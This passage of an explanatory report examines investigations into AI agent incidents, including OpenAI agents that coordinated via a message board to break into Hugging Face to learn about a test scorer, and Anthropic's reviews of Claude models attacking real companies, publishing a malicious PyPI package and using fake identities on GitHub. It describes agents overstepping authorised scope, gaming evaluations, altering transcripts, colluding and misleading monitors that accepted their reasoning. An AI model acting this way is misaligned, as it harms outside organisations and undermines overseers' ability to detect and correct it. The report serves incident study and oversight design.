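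Some actions made sense only at the level of these projects. Several agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments that would give the others information about the scorer. In a single run's transcript, such an experiment could look like a blunder that ended the run, but the messages show that other agents had asked for it, sometimes pressing hard, and were waiting for the result.

### Tracing messages to their writers

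The investigators matched each message to a transcript by finding the tool call that had written it. The surrounding transcript let them see what the agent had just read, why it wrote the message and which agents responded. A message by itself was easy to misread. The investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a joint project, and learned that it was an agent's name after a larger set of transcripts arrived.

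The same method showed how much evidence was missing. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages, and 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face. They found the writers of only three of these in the transcripts. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, and its own larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

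OpenAI then provided 1,196 more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages and asked an AI agent to search every transcript for the writer of each. It found the exact tool call for 93 messages and linked six more to a particular agent or to a script an agent had written, but couldn't trace the remaining one.

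The investigators concluded that the agents in these transcripts had produced "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. This is slightly too confident if it rests on the sample alone, because one miss in 100 is statistically compatible with about 5% of messages coming from other agents. They estimated that the transcripts covered a smaller share of the agents' activity, a bit over 90%, because some transcripts ended early and others had gaps where an agent's software environment had reset to an earlier state.

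The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators needed to establish which agents had influenced others. They started from points where an agent had learned the time, for instance by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times in between. In about 139,000 tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The tests came disproportionately from stretches with many known times. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and the order of events is less reliable near the start or end of a transcript.

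About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators counted preparatory work, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, as taking part, and some of the 700 may have joined only briefly. The number would presumably be smaller if it included only agents that entered Hugging Face's systems.

### Test answers or the scorer

Hugging Face inferred from its reconstruction that the agent wanted to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own", as Schneier quotes it. The evidence fits this explanation well. The agents were taking a test, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain solutions to that test or a similar one.

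Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by an unintended route. They hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would show how this check worked. Many were also already confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution.

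The agents' belief about the transcripts was wrong. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. An observer who knew only the real situation would misunderstand the agents' reasons, as in Ward and colleagues' example of Louis and his uncle.

The investigators also had AI agents label the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new participants, on the morning of July 11. One agent could have several reasons.

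| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

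The AI analyst chose one main reason for each agent. It judged that about 60% wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% wanted solutions or records of other runs. The second group is ambiguous, because an agent could use another run's record either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels carefully. The agents in the sample had also joined an attack that others had started, and they often had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

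METR and Redwood had better evidence about motive because they could read the agents' messages and reasoning. Hugging Face's evidence was strongest on what the agents did and which data they took. The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Asking "Why?" in Anscombe's sense gives three purposes. The agents entered Hugging Face to obtain data, wanted the data to learn about the scorer, and wanted to learn about the scorer to pass their tests. Hugging Face's account is right about the first and last purposes but apparently wrong about the middle one for most of the agents.

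Removing the solutions from Hugging Face might have stopped agents that wanted answers, but not agents that wanted to understand the scorer. Those agents might have had no reason to attack if they had been given clear information about the scoring. A rerun with that information could test this, but the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

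OpenAI described the motive more broadly, saying that the models had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). This is generous, because the agents had often given up on solving their tasks and were trying to get a pass by other means. According to the security company HiddenLayer, OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation, and METR and Redwood's findings support that description.

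### What the agents knew

Fortune went further than OpenAI and wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". METR and Redwood's report, published about a month later, contradicts this. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that judged the attack to be an intended part of its task, but they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts, so other agents could have been exceptions.

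A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it kept using other stolen credentials. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with this restraint.

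OpenAI's statement about malicious intent is therefore consistent with the evidence that agents knew they were out of scope, because the two concern different outcomes. The agents aimed to pass their tests, and many knew they had no permission to enter Hugging Face, but there is little sign that they wanted to damage it. In the Model Penal Code's terms, this is evidence of knowledge about the unauthorised access, whatever one concludes about the damage.

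The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a person what was happening. They found between three and six, none of which told anyone. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to contact anyone but didn't look for one.

### One attacker or 700

In its timeline, Hugging Face still described a single attacker, as it had in its first disclosure, even after OpenAI had identified the models as its own. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's description of "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". The description was reasonable given what Hugging Face could see, since the agents had used one outside base for the whole campaign. Wijk and colleagues could see separate runs, each with its own task, reasoning and remaining budget.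 They attributed about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Who acted | Evidence for this description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | Shared models, credentials and outside base | Differences in the agents' aims, and the agents that refused |
| About 700 agents | Separate runs with their own tasks and reasoning | Their influence on one another |
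| A group | Assignments, shared rules and experiments for others' benefit | Conflicts, and work that nobody had assigned |

The way the agents made some of their decisions supports describing them as a group. For example, one agent gained access to an email account and considered using it to ask a researcher for a private dataset. It first asked the board for consent. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. A reviewer who read only the first agent's run would see that it held back but would need the second agent's reasoning to understand the objection.

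The agents also assigned work to one another. One coordinator, PHASEONE[big] (the investigators removed part of its name), sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. But it wasn't a main coordinator of the Hugging Face attack. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the motive study joined partly because of an assignment. The group's rules didn't always work. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

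Different purposes need different levels of description. A damage report can treat the break-in as one event, because Hugging Face suffered one intrusion. A finding about what an agent knew or wanted has to refer to that agent's run, because the agents had different reasons and a few refused to take part. Explaining why hundreds of agents changed course within hours requires a description of the group. But the 700 participants should not be counted as 700 independent cases of misconduct, because nearly all of them used the same model and they were reading one another's messages.

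The start date of the attack also depends on who is describing it. Hugging Face's list of actions begins on July 9, when the agents were setting up their outside base. On the message board, an agent first asked for Hugging Face credentials on July 9, another found some on July 10, and the attack itself began on July 11. These dates don't conflict, but each would give a reviewer a different answer about how long OpenAI had to intervene.

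None of these descriptions settles who is legally responsible, which is a question about what people at OpenAI knew and which risks they took. Schneier asks why the American authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the internet in 1988. A commenter on his blog replies that prosecutors proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness.

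### When AI analysts describe other agents

The three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read in full. They relied on AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, chose excerpts and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves, but they acknowledge often having to defer to the AI analysts' judgement.

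In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft code change to a private Hugging Face project, describing it as temporary network diagnostics. The AI analyst that wrote up the incident didn't make clear that the description was deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call its account substantially misleading. When they asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying. It argued that other agents on the board had approved the submission, and that the submitting agent might have thought the project's owner had approved it too.

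The second analyst treated the board's approval as authorisation, but the agents on the board had no authority over Hugging Face's code and couldn't bring the submission within the agent's scope by agreeing to it. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying. More generally, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is particularly harmful in safety review, where a reviewer has to compare the agent's own description with other descriptions.

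This affects one of the report's more reassuring findings, an AI analyst's conclusion that agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The misleading code submission is among the strongest examples of hiding from people, and an AI analyst had understated it. The analysts could have described other examples so mildly that nobody looked further.

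The wording of a question also changed the results. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, though the investigators think it missed some cases. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Neither figure means much without its definition, and quoting only the higher one could make the same agents seem more than twice as devious.

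Some mistakes were simpler. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors and expect that others remain. They still think a study of this size would have been impossible in the available time without AI help, which seems right. Having a model from another developer repeat some of the searches would have been useful, because the same tendencies would have been less likely to affect both sets of results.

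### Could the agents have changed the evidence?

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had altered, apparently only in small tests. Wijk and colleagues couldn't exclude more extensive changes, because a successful alteration might leave no trace. They think such changes are unlikely, since they would have expected to find some intermediate cases and found none.

Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but the investigators never saw an attempt succeed. The board is less reliable as evidence after July 13, when the period they studied ended, because some agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it by July 19 and OpenAI didn't copy it until July 20. Part of Hugging Face's evidence came from logs on the outside machine, which the agents controlled, so they might have been able to change those too. Comparing these logs with the platform's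 own reduces this risk for actions that reached Hugging Face, but not for actions that stayed on the outside machine.

The tracing test also helps check for deleted actions. If an agent had removed an action from its transcript but left the resulting message on the board, the investigators would have found a message they couldn't trace to a writer. They found only one in their sample of 100, so widespread deletion of this kind seems unlikely. The test can't detect changes to actions that produced no message.

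### What the inquiry left out

METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The agreement covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and that they continued to compromise its infrastructure after July 13, but the agreement covered neither matter.

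These limits leave a gap in the evidence about the intrusion itself. noze had complained that Hugging Face's timeline came from one of the two companies involved and that no outside forensic team had confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues independently examined how the agents behaved, but relied on the timelines published by Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack.

The investigators could request data from OpenAI but couldn't retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their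 wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The most obvious objection to their method, which Wijk and colleagues raise themselves, is that GPT-5.6 Sol was analysing an incident in which other copies of it had taken part. They noticed no lies, but they couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, and they worried that reading messages about collusion might encourage it to collude. The objection is more serious for the findings on motive and deception, which rely on the model's interpretation, than for the message count or the tracing test, where a person can check the matching text.

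The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The conclusion about their motive therefore applies to a few days in July, when many of the agents had impossible tasks and were mistaken about how OpenAI would score their work.

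## Incident catalogues and companies' reviews of their own agents

The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in examined one incident closely. METR has compiled a catalogue that compares many smaller incidents in less detail. Anthropic has reviewed several intrusions by its own agents, and it had the advantage of being able to rerun the models involved.

### Two scales for 44 incidents

METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR collected its cases for the Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the project.

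METR rates each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user, erasing evidence or discouraging the user from investigating a false claim.

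Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight a company would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. Seven of the incidents come from that model's system card, the safety document Anthropic published with it, so a different grader would have been a better choice.

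In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The other 19 incidents presumably involved only one of the two, and a single verdict of "misaligned" would hide this difference.

OpenAI's long-running internal model worked around a security check but told its user it was doing so. It would score for overreach but for little or no deception. An agent that stays inside its assigned folder but claims to have run tests it never ran would score for deception but for little or no overreach. Tighter permissions could have stopped the first agent, but they would not stop the second from making false claims, so its user needs a way to check them.

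Neither scale measures damage. Overreach includes only what an agent did knowingly, so the thorough agent that sent Pat a password without recognising it wouldn't qualify for the catalogue. An agent that read one forbidden file out of curiosity might qualify, even if it harmed nobody.

### What the catalogue leaves out

The 44 incidents aren't a representative sample. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes about misconduct more than how often its models misbehave. Two companies shared the last two incidents anonymously.

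The catalogue also can't show how common misconduct is, because it leaves out runs in which nothing went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* is more useful for that question, as it examined 8,600 real transcripts from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from internal use of coding agents. In the public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. At the 1.9% rate, a company with 10,000 similar sessions a week would have about 190 severe cases to review.

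METR reports that no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is only partly reassuring, since an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld more serious incidents.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model would, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An agent that has to plan in writing would therefore find it much harder to avoid detection by monitors that read its plans.

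### Anthropic's two verdicts

Anthropic changed its verdict on the same actions by its own agents between July and September 2026. On July 23, it began searching the transcripts of its hacking tests for cases in which a model might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had detected the intrusion. Without the transcripts, these incidents might have remained unknown.

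All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, similar to those in ExploitGym. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope or limited where the agent could look for the flag.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the agents had mostly reasoned as if the internet were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) withdrew that judgement. The company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the agents' beliefs based on what they said they believed. It now found biased reasoning, where an agent interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

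The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* gave a description closer to the first, writing that "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it". This accurately describes how each run began. But the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and whether it still describes the agent later on depends on what the agent had learned by then.

The second assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is some evidence that the search worked, but Claude was reviewing other copies of Claude, which raises the same doubts as the use of OpenAI's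 model in the Hugging Face inquiry.

### A real company with a familiar name

Two true descriptions of the same conduct can lead to opposite verdicts, as in the case of Claude Opus 4.7. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It broke into the real company's application, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

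The agent's goal was still to find a user's name, as instructed, but the effect of its actions was to copy and destroy a real company's data. The agent knew the company was real and wrote so in its reasoning. When Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked whether the agent was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Because the company's system was reachable and had the right name, the agent assumed that the company was taking part.

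Neither fact could put the company's system in scope. The prompt had given the agent a target machine, and only the real company could consent to an attack on its own application. To decide whether the system was in scope, a reviewer would need the prompt, the identity of the system's owner and any agreement between the owner and the organisers. A reviewer could not tell from the commands alone, because the agent would have used much the same ones on a legitimate target.

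Anthropic tested which part of the agent's description mattered by replaying the transcript with different evidence. The agent acted against the company in 69% of replays, and in about 67% when a registration record showed that the company was a long-established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those actions were limited to reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

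This is good evidence that the agent's conduct depended on its belief that it had permission. It intended to break into a real company's system, but probably didn't intend to do so without authorisation. Anthropic still calls the conduct reckless because the agent almost never asked who had authorised the attack. Under the Model Penal Code, the conduct looks closer to negligence, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

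### Did Mythos 5 think the internet was simulated?

Claude Mythos 5 gave a different account of what it was doing. It had read that a user at its simulated target would regularly install a certain Python package, and nobody had registered that package's name on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic thinks this could have been the exercise's intended solution. Uploading the package might therefore have been within scope in a simulation, but on the real internet it was an attack on anyone who installed it.

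The agent spent most of the session trying to open an account on PyPI. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter the company's live database.

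Early on, the agent noticed that the protection on PyPI's registration page looked like something from the real internet. It reasoned that an upload to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was probably in a simulation and went ahead.

To test this belief, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's tool calls one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the agent's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the earlier context biased the agent. The comparison probably overstates the bias, though, because the other copies hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the agent some reason to interpret the same results differently.

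In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real increased the share in which it said so from about 11% to 88%. It still continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger evidence. Opus 4.7, by contrast, responded to evidence about permission.

Stating unambiguously in the tool results that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica had more effect. The agent then never uploaded the package by the original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped the agent in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three more turns followed it. The agent's own earlier actions apparently made it less responsive to an instruction that it had understood.

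Anthropic also examined the model's internal states and found weak signs of unspoken doubt. One of its tools produced descriptions such as "this is real" for 44 of the 234 actions where the agent's reasoning referred to a simulation. The tool can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The replays are better evidence that the agent disregarded a risk than that it secretly knew the truth.

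| Agent | What its reasoning said it was attacking | What changed its conduct in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's system that was part of the exercise | Evidence that it lacked permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Systems on a simulated internet | An explicit statement that the host was real, or a recent reminder of scope |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets on a replica of the internet | Reasoning that began by stating that the target was real |
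| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Not tested |

The internal research model stopped on its own when it recognised the name of a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A reviewer who saw only the original transcript would have greatly overestimated the model's judgement. But when Anthropic gave the model a way to end an impossible task without a penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

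An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but failed because of another mistake in the setup. It tried to abort it seven more times during the run. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four incidents, which seems reasonable, although the agent also read one person's private information and changed an outside system's settings.

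### A second Mythos 5 incident

Mythos 5 behaved worse in a similar exercise for which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's separate assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the agent went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, a faulty connection couldn't explain these actions.

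Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes the most serious case. The agent submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attack failed. In AISI's follow-up tests, the agent often continued even after learning that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that its actions could cause harm.

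This weakens the more hopeful finding from the PyPI replays, where plainly stating the facts was enough to stop the original plan. It also weakens the argument that the agent misunderstood its situation. When Anthropic replayed the GitHub transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The difference suggests that the circumstances alone don't explain Mythos 5's behaviour.

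The fake identities also don't fit METR's scales well, because they deceived an outsider, the maintainer, and METR's definition of deception focuses on hiding conduct from users and monitors. A reviewer could record this deception separately, as Anthropic reported that its models hadn't tried to conceal evidence in the four earlier incidents.

### When a monitor accepts the agent's description

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which reads transcripts after the agent has acted, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning from the transcripts, leaving only the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

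In the CUAHarm experiments, giving the monitor access to the reasoning usually improved detection, but there too it sometimes misled the monitor. A sensible response would be to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and send cases where the two results differ to a person.

The monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because the agent eventually noticed the harm it had caused and wrote it down in its reasoning. Nothing in the agent's prompts, tool calls or results triggered an alarm, so without the reasoning the monitor would have missed the incident. Another monitor, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked too much like a normal exercise.

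### What counts as leaving the sandbox

In September, Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulated environments. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Their actions would be unacceptable on a real system, but it is hard to say how often they would repeat them there. The automated program that ran the test also tried to provoke misconduct, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

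Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a later test, Siren, that used more ordinary work. Anthropic gave six models routine maintenance tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, and left credentials or files outside the sandboxes that could help the models finish. Its four newest models looked outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5.

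A company could truthfully report that its agents tried to look outside the sandbox in about a quarter of tests, or that they misused outside material in about 1%. The first figure helps someone decide how strong the sandbox must be, while the second is more informative about how the agents treat boundaries once they have found a way through. Neither is a safe estimate of how the agents would behave in real use, because in 43–67% of scenarios the four newest models mentioned that they might be in a test.

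### What investigators need to see

Most of these findings required more than transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include the model's training data, contextual factors include what the agent encounters while working, and cognitive factors include misunderstanding a request. In the Opus 4.7 case, the open connection and the company's familiar name were contextual factors, and the agent's assumption about permission was a cognitive one. If training made that assumption more likely, that would be a system factor.

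Besides activity logs, investigators need documentation of the system, access to the system and information about the agent's tools. A company doesn't have to include all of this in its incident report, as long as it keeps the material for investigators who ask.

METR proposed a more demanding list in July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, an inquiry should first establish:

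- which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards
- how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident
- whether it tried to deceive people or colluded with other copies
- whether it would have done something worse in different circumstances

Investigators should then ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. For this, METR wants them to be able to run the models, reconstruct the incident, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggests retraining models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR allows for a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner.

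Anthropic's own assessment found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive conduct acceptable on the grounds that it was in a simulation. These cases were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of faults in the environment. Milder forms of biased reasoning were more common but didn't increase during training. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause, and an outside investigator without access to the training records couldn't have looked for one.

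METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. This access is much broader than what METR had at OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that the investigation was under way. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November 5 report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research came from a separate project. That report therefore doesn't confirm or contradict Anthropic's account of the intrusions.

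Some outside reviews involve less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could veto the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find weak arguments in it but not incidents that the company left out.

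### What a log can prove

The evidence that distinguished these cases came from parts of the record that are optional in common log formats, such as reasoning in Harbor's format and messages in OpenTelemetry's. A log without reasoning wouldn't have shown that Opus 4.7 thought it was authorised, and Anthropic couldn't have tested how other copies of Mythos 5 interpreted the tool results if the log had omitted them.

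Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the log. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable by giving each entry a short code, called a hash, that depends on the entry and on the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry and H is a hash function, for which finding two inputs with the same result is practically impossible. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes or delete the final entries, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a system that the agent and its operators can't change.

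A hash chain protects only the entries in the log. If the harness in the report-email example had failed to record the call that sent the email, the hashes of the remaining entries would still match. To find the missing email, a reviewer would have to compare the log with a separate record, such as the mail server's. A reviewer would also need a separate record to find activity that continues after the agent has exited, like the scheduled job in Bao and colleagues' test.

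The law doesn't yet fill these gaps. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

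For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify how detailed a log entry must be. It sets minimum contents, such as the time of each use, the database searched and the people who checked the result, only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore argue that a log of tool calls is sufficient, even if it omits the operations that show their effects or the reasoning that bears on intent. An agent that only compiles weekly reports probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't require its operator to keep any log.
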